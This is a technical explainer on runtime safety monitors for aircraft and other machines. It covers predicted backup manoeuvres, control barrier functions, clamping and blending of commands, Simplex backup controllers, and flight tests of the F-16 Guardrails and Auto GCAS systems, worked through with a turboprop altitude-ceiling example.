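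$\min\left\{\,h_b(\varphi(T,x)),\; \min\limits_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi(\theta,x))\right\} \ge 0$

Here $\varphi(\theta,x)$ is the predicted condition after $\theta$ seconds of the manoeuvre, starting from $x$. $h$ is the margin to the limits, and $h_b$ is zero or positive inside the known-safe region. The F-16's backup manoeuvre for altitude limits and geographical boundaries (geofences) was a 180° turn at constant altitude.

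The turboprop's backup manoeuvre could be to level off at 0.1 g and then hold altitude. Its known-safe region would be level flight at or below 25,000 feet. In a five-second simulation from 24,700 feet, the aircraft reaches about 24,910 feet but is still climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute, and it would pass 25,000 feet about three seconds later. The manoeuvre therefore fails the requirement to end in level flight, even though a check of the five-second path alone would pass it.

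If a simulated path fails, this shows only that one particular manoeuvre would not work. In the F-16 tests, the filter began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and Singletary and colleagues suggest that a better backup manoeuvre could reduce this margin. Another option is to simulate several manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues cite a mid-air collision avoidance system that evaluates nine. Such a monitor can wait until only one manoeuvre still works and act just before that one fails too.

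### How far ahead to predict

A monitor that predicts only a short time ahead needs a large known-safe region. If the turboprop's monitor simulated only five seconds and accepted only level flight at the end, it would refuse every climb faster than about 970 feet per minute, because the aircraft could not level off from a faster climb in time. It would refuse these climbs even at 10,000 feet, where the aircraft is in no danger of exceeding the ceiling.

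The designer could extend the prediction to 16 seconds, long enough to level off from the maximum climb rate, or expand the known-safe region to include some climbs as well as level flight. If the region included every condition that satisfied the stopping rule, the monitor would not need to simulate anything. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat the precomputed check as a simulated check whose path has shrunk to a single point. A larger region takes more work before the machine enters service, while a longer path takes more computing during operation and gives errors more time to grow.

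Engineers often define the known-safe region from their knowledge of the machine. A car can stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its region might consist of circles that it can fly repeatedly. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) simulates an aircraft that flies at 200 metres per second and turns at 45° of bank, which gives a turning radius of about 4.1 kilometres. A circle counts as safe if its centre is at least that radius, plus a margin, from the geofence. The aircraft can fly round such a circle until its fuel runs out.

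A 16-second prediction in steps of a tenth of a second needs 160 steps, so a monitor that repeats it ten times a second must calculate 1,600 steps every second. For an aircraft model with eight variables, each step involves eight equations. Some methods, including those that use control barrier functions to correct commands gradually, must also calculate how the predicted path would shift if the current state changed. With $n$ variables, this raises the number of equations from $n$ to $n + n^2$, or 72 for the eight-variable aircraft. Van Wijk and colleagues reduce this number to $3n$, or 24, by considering only mixtures of the primary and backup commands.

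Antonakis and Kraïem found that an ordinary personal computer could predict a simulated aircraft's motion four seconds ahead and update its correction ten times a second. The computation their method requires grows in proportion to how far ahead it predicts. They left fitting it into a real flight control system for later work.

### Errors in the prediction

Small errors matter more in long predictions. If the turboprop model's value for the aircraft's acceleration as it levels off is wrong by 0.01 g, the predicted altitude will be off by about 4 feet after 5 seconds and 41 feet after 16 seconds. Precomputed sets are also sensitive to model errors. A designer who assumed 0.1 g for an aircraft that could manage only 0.09 g would underestimate its stopping distance by 43 feet.

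A simulated check is easier to update when the machine or its surroundings change. If the turboprop takes on more cargo or a controller on the ground moves a geofence, the monitor can simulate the manoeuvre with the new values. A precomputed set might need to be recalculated, unless engineers have already prepared a version for the new situation.

A monitor can also allow for errors by estimating every state the machine might reach under a stated range of disturbances, rather than predicting a single path. These states make up the reachable set. Calculating it exactly is usually difficult, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to enclose it in a box with a single simulation of a related model that has twice as many variables. Every state in the box has to be safe, so a wider range of disturbances makes the monitor more restrictive. The guarantee depends on that range covering the gusts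 and modelling errors that actually occur.

Antonakis and Kraïem used a neural network to predict the aircraft's motion, which makes errors harder to bound. They trained it on 362 seconds of simulated flight. Such a network can be badly wrong in conditions unlike its training data, but its estimated uncertainty rises sharply there. Their method uses this rise as a warning and steers the aircraft back towards familiar conditions, without a written limit on angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing). In three aggressive test sequences, it kept the angle of attack and the sideways angle of the airflow within 15°, whereas the angle of attack had reached as much as 50° without protection. They tested only a few sequences, all in simulation, and did not prove that the method would work in others. Familiar conditions are not necessarily safe, since the training flights included deliberate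 losses of control.

Even with an accurate model, a check can miss a violation because the computer tests the predicted path only at separate points. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 200 metres between points one second apart, so it could cross a restricted strip 150 metres wide without any point falling inside the strip.

Hobbs and colleagues consider sampled checks good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest shorter steps or tighter limits where they are not. The extra margin depends on the aircraft's speed. Every moment on the path is within half a second of a checked point, so the aircraft is never more than 100 metres from one. If every checked point is more than 100 metres from the strip, the aircraft cannot enter it.

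### Several limits at once

A monitor can combine several limits by calculating the margin to each and keeping the smallest:

$h(x) = \min\limits_i h_i(x)$

The monitor takes the smallest margin over all the limits, which is negative exactly when the machine has broken at least one of them. For a simulated check, it takes the smallest margin over the whole path as well.

The margins may have different units. At 24,000 feet, with a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute and 97% torque, the turboprop has margins of 1,000 feet, 1,000 feet per minute and 3 percentage points. A simple pass-or-fail check uses only the sign of each margin, so the units don't affect it. But if the monitor acts more strongly as a margin shrinks, designers have to put the margins on a common scale, because 3 points of torque and 3 feet of altitude are not equally urgent. Singletary and colleagues, for example, converted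 the F-16's distance from a geofence into the time the aircraft would take to reach it.

A condition that is safe for each limit separately may still be unsafe for all of them together. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a geofence just above its altitude floor. It could avoid the geofence with a very steep turn, or stay above the floor by keeping its wings level, but neither manoeuvre necessarily satisfies both limits. A level turn at a bank angle $\phi$ requires a load factor of $1/\cos\phi$, which is 2 g at 60° and 3.9 g at 75°. If the load limit is 4 g, the aircraft cannot hold its altitude in a turn steeper than about 75.5°, so at 200 metres per second a level turn has a radius of at least 1,050 metres.

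A monitor that tested a separate manoeuvre for each limit could pass a command that left the aircraft 800 metres from the geofence and flying straight towards it. To prevent this, at least one simulated manoeuvre must satisfy all the limits at once. The F-16's level turn was designed to do this by turning the aircraft away from the geofence at constant altitude. In one test, the pilot flew towards both the geofence and the altitude floor, and the filter banked the aircraft to about 60° while commanding up to 3 g to keep it above the floor.

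Some systems have a separate monitor and recovery manoeuvre for each danger. Hobbs and colleagues describe one such system that responds to the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the system avoids the ground first, even if that means crossing the geofence. Engineers can verify and replace each monitor separately, but the component that chooses between them becomes harder to verify.

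An integrated system looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits. It can also move the geofence inwards when the aircraft is near the ground, to leave room for both recoveries. This gives better results but costs much more and takes longer to develop. If a gust or a failure leaves no manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, the system has to break one of them. The smallest margin does not determine which one, so the designer has to rank the limits in advance, for instance by allowing the aircraft to cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground.

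## Refusing, clamping and correcting a command

The machine needs a command at every step of the control loop, so a monitor that doesn't pass on a request unchanged must send a different command. Suppose the turboprop is at 24,700 feet, 300 feet below its ceiling, and climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when its controller requests 3,000. The monitor might reject the request and hold the last rate it accepted, or clamp the request by replacing it with the nearest permitted rate. It might also lower the permitted rate as the aircraft nears the ceiling, or blend the request with a safe alternative such as level flight.

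| Response | Climb rate sent on | What the controller should be told | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject and hold | 1,000 ft/min | That the monitor refused the request, and which earlier command is in force | The held command becomes out of date |
| Clamp to a fixed range | 3,000 ft/min | Nothing, as the request has not changed | It takes no account of the distance to the ceiling |
| Limit by distance | 1,800 ft/min | The rate sent and the present limit | The limit may fall faster than the aircraft can slow its climb |
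| Blend with level flight | About 1,900 ft/min | The rate sent and the weight given to level flight | It alters safe commands too, and may cause oscillation |

In each case the autopilot's inner loop turns the climb rate in the second column into the elevator movements that will produce it, and sends those to the actuators. The controller may receive no notice of the change. In the basic architecture that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the controller gets measurements of the machine but no copy of the command that the monitor sent, unless a designer adds that signal.

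### Holding the last command

The held rate of 1,000 feet per minute was safe when the monitor accepted it, but it becomes unsafe as the aircraft nears the ceiling. Levelling off from that rate at 0.1 g takes 43 feet, so the aircraft would have to begin within about 15 seconds. If the monitor kept repeating the old command, the aircraft would pass the ceiling after 18 seconds. The monitor therefore has to check a held command at every step, as it does a new one. The same danger arises if the controller crashes and its last command remains in memory. Hobbs and colleagues describe software checks for missing "heartbeat" signals, which a component sends regularly to show that it is still running.

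Rejection can also cause sudden jumps. Suppose the monitor accepts rates up to 1,800 feet per minute and holds the last accepted rate, 1,000, while the controller gradually lowers its request from 3,000. When the request reaches 1,800, the command jumps by 800 feet per minute. If the monitor substituted level flight instead, a request that wavered around 1,800 would make the output alternate between 1,800 and zero. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

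### Clamping to a fixed range

Clamping avoids these jumps because a small change in the request never produces a larger change in the output. However, the turboprop's limit is 3,000 feet per minute at every altitude, so the clamp does not change this request. If the aircraft increased its climb rate at 0.1 g, it would reach the ceiling in about nine seconds, by then climbing at roughly 2,800 feet per minute.

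Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard clamping, which leaves every permitted value unchanged, from smooth clamping, which makes the output approach the limit gradually. One smooth version uses the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. Scaled to the turboprop's limit, it would turn a request for 1,500 feet per minute into 1,386 and a request for 3,000 into 2,285. The output has no sharp corner at the limit, which suits methods that calculate slopes, but the controller almost never gets the exact value it requested.

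Clamping a target can also let the aircraft briefly exceed the limit. If the monitor replaces a target altitude of 27,000 feet with 25,000, the aircraft may still overshoot 25,000 slightly before settling. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* notes that aircraft commonly use this kind of clamping, and that it can allow violations while the aircraft is responding to a new target.

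### Control barrier functions

The distance-based limit of 1,800 feet per minute comes from a simple control barrier function. This is a safe-set margin, $h(x)$, like the one that engineers compute in advance, but the monitor also restricts how quickly it may shrink:

$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$

Here $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change, and $\alpha$ is a function that equals zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. A machine far from its limit may therefore approach it quickly. At the limit, $\dot h$ must be zero or positive, so the margin cannot shrink further. $h$ is a control barrier function only if, at every point in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

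The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains informally that the margin may then shrink no faster than an exponential decay. For the turboprop, $h$ is the distance to the ceiling and $\dot h$ is the climb rate, $c$, with its sign reversed. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 per second, the condition becomes:

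$c \le 0.1 \times 300 = 30$ feet per second, or 1,800 feet per minute

An aircraft that followed this limit exactly from 24,700 feet would be 110 feet below the ceiling after ten seconds and 41 feet below it after twenty. Its climb rate would fall in proportion, to 660 and then about 240 feet per minute.

The calculation assumes that the aircraft immediately achieves whatever climb rate it receives. If the command is an acceleration, it has no immediate effect on how quickly the altitude margin shrinks, and the condition cannot restrict it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the margin's rate of change must depend directly on the command, although extended versions of the method can handle longer chains of cause and effect. Another solution is to include speed in the margin. For the object approaching an obstacle in the earlier example, with distance $d$, speed $v$ and acceleration $u$ between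 −1 and 1, they use $h = 2d - v^2$. The condition is then:

$-2v(1 + u) + \alpha(2d - v^2) \ge 0$

Suppose the object is 8 units from the obstacle and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. At a speed of 2, it may accelerate at up to 0.5; at 3, it must brake at 0.42 or more; and at 4, it must brake fully. Doubling $\gamma$ to 1 would let it accelerate slightly at a speed of 3, but it would then have to brake more sharply nearer the obstacle. Designers therefore choose between an early, gentle intervention and a late, abrupt one.

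### The closest safe command

Many commands may satisfy the barrier condition, and a monitor can choose the one closest to the request. For a machine whose condition changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, the choice is:

$u_{act} = \arg\min\limits_{u \in U} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$

- $u_{des}$ and $u_{act}$ are, as before, the command requested and the command sent.
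- $U$ is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, and $u$ is any candidate from it.
- $\|u - u_{des}\|^2$ is the squared difference between the candidate and the request, added up over all the separate inputs. "Arg min" means the candidate that makes it smallest.
- $x$ is the machine's condition. $f(x)$ is how that condition would change with a command of zero, and $g(x)$ is how strongly each input changes it.
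- $\nabla h(x)$ is how much the margin changes with each variable in $x$, so the expression to the left of the inequality sign is $\dot h$.

Engineers call this a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is squared and the conditions are linear in $u$. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach for use in cars and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

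With one safety condition and no actuator limits, the answer is a short formula. Let $a = \nabla h(x) \cdot g(x)$ and $b = \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) + \alpha(h(x))$, so that the condition reads $au + b \ge 0$. Then:

$u_{act} = u_{des} + \max\left\{0,\; -\dfrac{a\,u_{des} + b}{a\,a^\top}\right\}a^\top$

The symbol $\top$ turns the row of numbers $a$ into a column. If the request satisfies the condition, the second term is zero and the monitor passes the request unchanged. For the turboprop, $a = -1$, $b = 30$ and $u_{des} = 50$ feet per second. The request falls short of the condition by 20, so the monitor subtracts 20 and sends 30 feet per second, the same 1,800 feet per minute as before.

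With more than one input, the correction changes only the part of the command that causes the problem. For example, a controller might request 4 metres per second east and 6 north for a drone 10 metres south of an east–west fence. If $\gamma$ is 0.3 per second, the northward speed may be at most 3. The closest safe command is 4 east and 3 north, so the drone slows its approach but keeps its full speed along the fence. An equal blend of the request and a hover command would also reduce the northward speed to 3, but it would unnecessarily halve the eastward speed.

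"Closest" depends on the units. A difference of 1 is trivial for a roll rate in degrees per second but large for a load factor in g. Designers therefore weight each input, and the weights determine which input the monitor changes most.

Small changes in the aircraft's condition should not make the chosen command jump. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the command varies continuously when the program also includes a control goal. It also gives conditions under which a disturbed machine that can no longer stay in the original safe set will remain in a slightly larger one.

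The monitor also has to finish the calculation on time. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) point out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that general-purpose solvers usually repeat a calculation until the answer stops changing much, which sets no firm limit on the number of steps. Such a solver may also fail without revealing whether a safe command exists. Their method gives an exact answer for problems with one safety condition and separate limits on each input. It takes at most $2n$ steps for $n$ inputs, or $n$ if the request was already within the actuators' limits. It also tests whether any solution exists.

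### When no command qualifies

A solution may not exist because the barrier condition can require more than the actuators can deliver. Suppose the turboprop is 500 feet below its ceiling and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, the maximum that a $\gamma$ of 0.1 allows at that distance. To stay within the falling limit, it has to reduce its climb rate by 5 feet per second every second, but at 0.1 g it can reduce it by only 3.22. The monitor then has no command to send, even though the aircraft could still level off more than 100 feet below the ceiling.

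Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.064 per second would solve this problem. The monitor would begin to restrict the climb about 780 feet below the ceiling instead of 500, and at 24,700 feet it would allow only about 1,150 feet per minute instead of 1,800. The aircraft would lose some climb performance, but it could always follow the limit.

In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for this kind of conflict in machines whose equations and limits are linear, and apply them to an aircraft example. The tests help a designer choose constants like $\gamma$, and can also identify conflicts that no choice of constants would remove. For those, the designer has to change the limit or provide a backup manoeuvre.

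Even when a safe command always exists, the machine may not reach its goal. If a round obstacle stands directly between a drone and its target, the monitor removes the whole command, so the drone stops in front of the obstacle and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and unbounded paths, in machines whose original controllers would have reached the target from any starting point. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives an example in which adding a filter to a simple linear system makes its state grow without limit under some conditions. The filter keeps the protected quantity in range but does not limit the others.

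### Blending and the F-16 tests

A blend avoids solving an optimisation problem during flight. Singletary and colleagues used one in Guardrails, the system that they tested on the X-62A, a modified F-16. It mixes the pilot's command with the command for a backup manoeuvre:

$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h\}}$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 when the system has full control and close to 0 when the pilot does. The margin $h$ is the smallest margin the aircraft would have during the predicted backup manoeuvre, and the constant $\beta$ sets how early the system begins to take over. For the turboprop, levelling off would use 43 of the 300 feet, leaving a margin of 257. If the designer chose $\beta$ so that $\beta h$ was 1 at this point, $\lambda$ would be 0.37. The blend would then be 63% of 3,000 plus 37% of zero, or 1,890 feet per minute.

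The formula reduces every request by the same proportion, unlike a barrier condition. A harmless request for 500 feet per minute would become 315, and even a descent away from the ceiling would begin more slowly than the controller requested.

The flights took place between 9 and 20 September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. An AI can also fly the X-62A, but a human flew it in all 14 tests, and Guardrails completed every one. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to breach a geofence, an altitude floor and the load-factor limits at the same time.

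The fixed clamp described earlier, not the blend, imposed the load-factor limits of 0.2 to 4 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent the small overshoots: narrowing the command range, or treating load factor as a condition limit and using a more detailed model of the actuators.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and $\lambda$ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, $\lambda$ fell quickly.

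While the pilot was pushing against a limit, however, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As it approached the limit, $\lambda$ rose and the backup manoeuvre pushed the aircraft away. The margin then grew, $\lambda$ fell, and the pilot's command pushed the aircraft back towards the limit. A stronger backup manoeuvre would have reduced the bouncing, as would a blending function that cut the pilot's authority more sharply near the limit. Singletary and colleagues made neither change because they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control there.

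van Wijk and colleagues found similar oscillations in simulation, and trace them to a blending function that designers choose by hand. Their alternative calculates the smallest weight on the backup command that satisfies the barrier condition. In the simplified turboprop example, with a $\gamma$ of 0.1, that weight is 0.4 and the aircraft again gets 1,800 feet per minute. For any request below 1,800, the weight is zero. This removed the oscillations for both a simple moving object and a fixed-wing aircraft, but only in simulation. The method still applies one weight to all inputs, so it would slow the drone along its fence as well as towards it.

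The F-16 results are good evidence that a blend can run on a full-size aircraft and keep it within several limits even when the pilot tries to exceed them. They support a general guarantee less strongly, because the mathematical proof applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack to prevent this.

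### Accumulated error

Many controllers include an integrator, which adds up the difference between the target and the measured value over time. This lets the controller correct small, persistent errors, such as those from a slightly weak engine. When a monitor holds the command back, the integrator keeps adding up the remaining error, a build-up engineers call integrator wind-up.

Suppose the turboprop's controller has a target climb rate of 3,000 feet per minute, and a monitor limits the climb to 1,800 for 20 seconds. Each second, the integrator adds a tenth of the 1,200 shortfall to the controller's command. After 20 seconds it has added 2,400, bringing the command to 5,400. The crew then lowers the target to 500. The command falls only to 2,900, which is still far above the limit, so the aircraft keeps climbing at 1,800. The integrator takes more than eight seconds to unwind enough for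 the climb to start slowing.

The clamp kept the aircraft at or below 1,800 feet per minute in this example, but the crew would see no response to their instruction for eight seconds. A simple remedy is to send the controller the rate that the monitor passed on, and to stop the integrator from accumulating while that rate differs from the one the controller commanded.

*Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (2025) adds a correction based on a control barrier function to the integrator's equation, and discusses a flight-control example. The correction keeps the accumulated error and the total command within bounds, but the machine may follow its target less accurately. *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (2020) applies the same idea to any controller that calculates how its command should change rather than the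 command itself. The method makes the smallest change to the controller's update that keeps both the command and the machine's state within a safe set. Both methods require access to the controller's internals, which a monitor for an unverified or purchased controller may not have.

### Effects on stability

An aircraft's controller and airframe form a feedback loop, which engineers design with stability margins. The gain margin is how far the strength of the loop's response can differ from the design before the aircraft becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation cycle. A monitor that corrects commands according to the aircraft's condition adds a second feedback path, which engineers did not include when they originally calculated these margins.

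In July 2026, *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* calculated how much a safety filter can reduce a controller's stability margins. Its first example is a simple simulated system with two variables, the second being the rate of change of the first. The controller alone has a gain margin of 8.14 decibels (a factor of about 2.6) and a phase margin of 47°, and these stay the same while the filter is inactive. Both margins fall to zero when the filter is holding the second variable at its limit.

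This is because the system has only one input, so once the filter is active, the limit alone determines the command and the controller's feedback has no effect. The first variable then changes at a fixed rate without correction, much as the turboprop's altitude would while a monitor held its climb rate at the maximum. In the simulations, every path stayed within the limits and still reached its target, so the loss does not mean that the system was about to go out of control. It matters because the controller's original margins can't be used to judge how the aircraft would cope with a modelling error or a disturbance while the filter is active.

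A more realistic example, a simulated missile with a pitch-rate limit, lost less stability margin. Its gain margin fell from 16.4 to 7.56 decibels and its phase margin from 73° to 44.5°. These reduced margins are only slightly below the 8.14 decibels and 47° that the paper, in its first example, calls consistent with typical flight-control requirements, yet it describes the missile's margins as very close to instability.

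The paper's remedy is to filter the controller's target. The filter uses a combined model of the aircraft and controller to predict how the aircraft will respond to a target, and picks the closest target that satisfies the barrier condition. The controller then works towards that target with its feedback intact. This can also reduce wind-up, because the controller compares the aircraft's state with a target the aircraft is allowed to reach.

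Filtering the target does not preserve the stability margins automatically. The corrected target still depends on the aircraft's condition, so it still creates a second feedback path. The paper proves that the aircraft's small motions will continue to die away at a chosen minimum rate if:

$\|B_{cl}\|\,L_\pi < \dfrac{\lambda_{min}(Q)}{2\|P\|}$

On the left, $\|B_{cl}\|$ measures how strongly a change of target affects the aircraft, and $L_\pi$ is the most the corrected target can change for a small change in the aircraft's condition. The right side is the original design's stability reserve. $P$ and $Q$ are matrices from a standard stability proof for the unfiltered aircraft, $\|P\|$ is the size of $P$, and $\lambda_{min}(Q)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$. A larger $\gamma$ lets the aircraft fly closer to its limit before the filter acts, but it may increase $L_\pi$ and use up more of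 the reserve. The designer therefore has to choose $\gamma$ for stability as well as safety.

The missile results do not show that the remedy performs better. The paper attributes the reduced margins to the ordinary filter in its text but to the proposed filter in its table. It also concludes that the two filters behave equivalently for this linear missile model. The stronger argument for filtering the target is that it leaves an approved controller unchanged.

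Guardrails already works in a similar position, because it sends load factor and roll rate targets to the F-16's own flight-control system. The aircraft still oscillated near its altitude limits, with the filter and the pilot forming a loop outside that system. The published flight results show altitude, bank angle and load factor over time, which is not enough to tell how much stability margin the aircraft had left.

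## Switching to a backup controller and returning control

Clamps, barrier functions and blends all start from the primary controller's request. If the turboprop's controller has failed and is sending random numbers, replacing each number with the nearest safe value will keep the aircraft within its limits but will not keep it on its intended course. A monitor can instead temporarily switch control to a simpler backup controller.

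### The Simplex design

The standard design for this is Simplex, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described in 1995. Hobbs and colleagues divide it into a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and decision logic. In the turboprop, the four parts might repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. The primary controller sends its command, here a request to keep climbing at 3,000 feet per minute.
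2. The backup controller works out its own command from the same measurements. It runs all the time, so it can take over without a delay. Its only task is to level off at 0.1 g and then hold altitude.
3. The monitor predicts where the primary controller's command would take the aircraft in the next step, and checks whether that condition is in the safe set.
4. The decision logic sends the primary controller's command to the actuators if the check passes and the backup controller's command if it fails. It never mixes the two.

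In the standard version, engineers must verify the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic before the machine enters service. Skoog and Hook hold the backup controller to the same assurance level as the monitor. Engineers must prove that the backup controller will keep the machine in the safe set from any condition in that set, but they need no such proof for the primary controller.

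The proof can be hard to obtain. If a machine's equations and limits are linear, engineers can use a standard method to calculate a suitable backup controller and switching rule. No direct method exists for nonlinear machines, which include most aircraft outside a narrow range of conditions.

### Black-box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. The backup controller generates a sequence of commands that begins with the primary controller's latest command. A decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine would stay within its limits throughout, even if it then repeated the last command forever. The module then sends the first command to the actuators and stores the rest as a plan.

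Suppose the turboprop is at 24,605 feet, climbing 5 feet in each step, and needs 388 feet to level off. The backup controller proposes climbing for one more step and then levelling off, which would end at 24,998 feet. The module accepts the sequence and the aircraft climbs to 24,610 feet. The next proposal would end at 25,003 feet, so the module rejects it and follows the stored plan, which levels the aircraft off at 24,998 feet. The aircraft would have stayed below its ceiling even if the backup controller had proposed nonsense or crashed at that point.

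The safety proof follows the same pattern. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces each plan only with one it has checked, so a safe plan always exists. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and uses the stored plan. The primary controller regains control automatically when it makes a request that leads to an acceptable sequence.

Engineers still have to trust the decision module, the model it uses for its simulations, and the assumed range of disturbances. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) classifies the design as safe only if the backup controller can recover from every condition within the limits. Mehmood and colleagues do not need this condition because their module must accept only sequences that stay safe forever. But permanent safety is difficult to check for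 a machine that never comes to rest, and they rely on geometric arguments for their own examples.

In one example, neural networks steer a group of simulated F-16s that must cross a circle without colliding. Two aircraft collide when the networks fly them directly. With the black-box design, 15 aircraft cross while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like traffic on a roundabout. The networks sometimes issue unsafe commands during this test, so the result supports the claim, at least in simulation, that the backup need not be reliable.

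### Backups for machines that cannot stop

A backup controller can land a drone at the nearest emergency site, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a manoeuvre it can safely continue until someone decides what to do next.

Level flight is the simplest option and works well for keeping the turboprop below its ceiling. It does not stop the aircraft from hitting a mountain or crossing a geofence ahead, so it is a safe backup only for certain limits or for a limited time. A loiter circle keeps the aircraft over ground that the monitor has already checked. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft fly circles that do not intersect, which would give people time to intervene.

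Spacecraft can use an orbit in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues describe one spacecraft flying near another that is orbiting a planet. At certain combinations of position and speed, the first traces an ellipse around the second without using its engines. If the whole ellipse lies outside the minimum separation, the backup controller only has to steer the spacecraft onto it and switch the thrusters off. In practice, it also has to correct small disturbances that would otherwise push the spacecraft off the ellipse.

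A pull-up gets an aircraft away from the ground quickly, but the aircraft loses speed as it climbs, so another controller has to take over within seconds. A human pilot can be the backup in almost any situation if the pilot is conscious, understands what has happened and has time to act.

Ancel et al. (2022) describe a NASA drone monitor that works independently of the autopilot. It assesses several kinds of risk during the flight and selects from a set of contingencies. The monitor carries out its choice by changing the autopilot's mode, and informs the remote pilot. Acting through the autopilot needs little extra equipment, but it would not help if the autopilot had failed.

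### When to switch

A monitor should switch while the backup controller can still recover. One common method simulates the primary controller for a few seconds and switches only if the simulated path breaks a limit, which can be too late. If the turboprop is at 24,740 feet and climbing at 50 feet per second, a five-second simulation ends at 24,990 feet, below the ceiling, so the monitor doesn't switch. But even if the backup controller started levelling off at 24,740 feet, the aircraft would climb to about 25,130 feet, above the ceiling.

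A ten-second simulation would have caught the problem in this case. Miller and colleagues show that simulating further ahead doesn't work in general, because for any simulation length there can be a machine that becomes unrecoverable before the simulation reveals the danger. The monitor has to check the backup controller's path instead.

Waiting until the last recoverable moment to switch keeps the primary controller in charge for as long as possible, but leaves no margin for a gust or a slow actuator. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a buffer inside the safe set, and a backup controller that moves the machine out of the buffer towards the interior of the set.

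### Returning control

In an unlatched design, the primary controller regains control as soon as its commands pass the check again. This can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. Suppose the turboprop's backup controller levels off just below the ceiling and then descends at 500 feet per minute. A fraction of a second into the descent, the aircraft has a little room to climb, so the decision logic returns control. The primary controller still has a target of 27,000 feet and pitches the nose up, and the decision logic switches back. The elevators could reverse several times a second. Monitors that reject commands outright also chatter like this, but switching controllers may change every command at once.

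One remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. The turboprop's monitor might wait until the aircraft is 300 feet below the ceiling before returning control. If the primary controller kept its faulty target, the aircraft would still go up and down, but only about once a minute. Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary.

A latched design keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues give several possible conditions: the backup has run for a fixed time, the machine has reached a particular configuration, or a person has assessed the problem and returned control. Some designs require a supervised computer reset first. For the turboprop, a latch that only the crew can release would end the cycle near the ceiling, because the crew could correct the target before returning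 control to the primary controller.

Latching can leave the machine with a less capable controller long after a brief fault has passed. A temporary latch suits a danger with a clear end, such as a hill that the aircraft has cleared. Waiting for a person to return control makes more sense when a fault could recur at any moment. In either case, the designer must also ensure that the primary controller's accumulated error is reset before it takes over again.

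### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented switch of this kind in regular service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a single automatic manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft to wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. The system repeatedly predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path would enter a safety buffer above the terrain, the system takes control. It holds control until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground, then returns it to the pilot.

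The developers chose a single escape manoeuvre that they could verify beforehand and that pilots already knew from training, rather than having the system calculate the best route for each situation. Pilots' familiarity with the manoeuvre contributed to their strongly positive view of the system.

#### The order of requirements

The developers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It may seem odd to put collisions last in a collision avoidance system, but Hobbs and colleagues report that the order was critical to its acceptance. The ranking affects when the system may act:

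- **Do no harm.** The manoeuvre must not leave the aircraft uncontrollable. The system therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when equipment that it depends on has failed.
- **Do not interfere.** It must not activate during a landing. It tells the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch the system off.
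- **Prevent collisions.** Subject to the other requirements, the system must start the manoeuvre when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain and stop as soon as the danger has passed.

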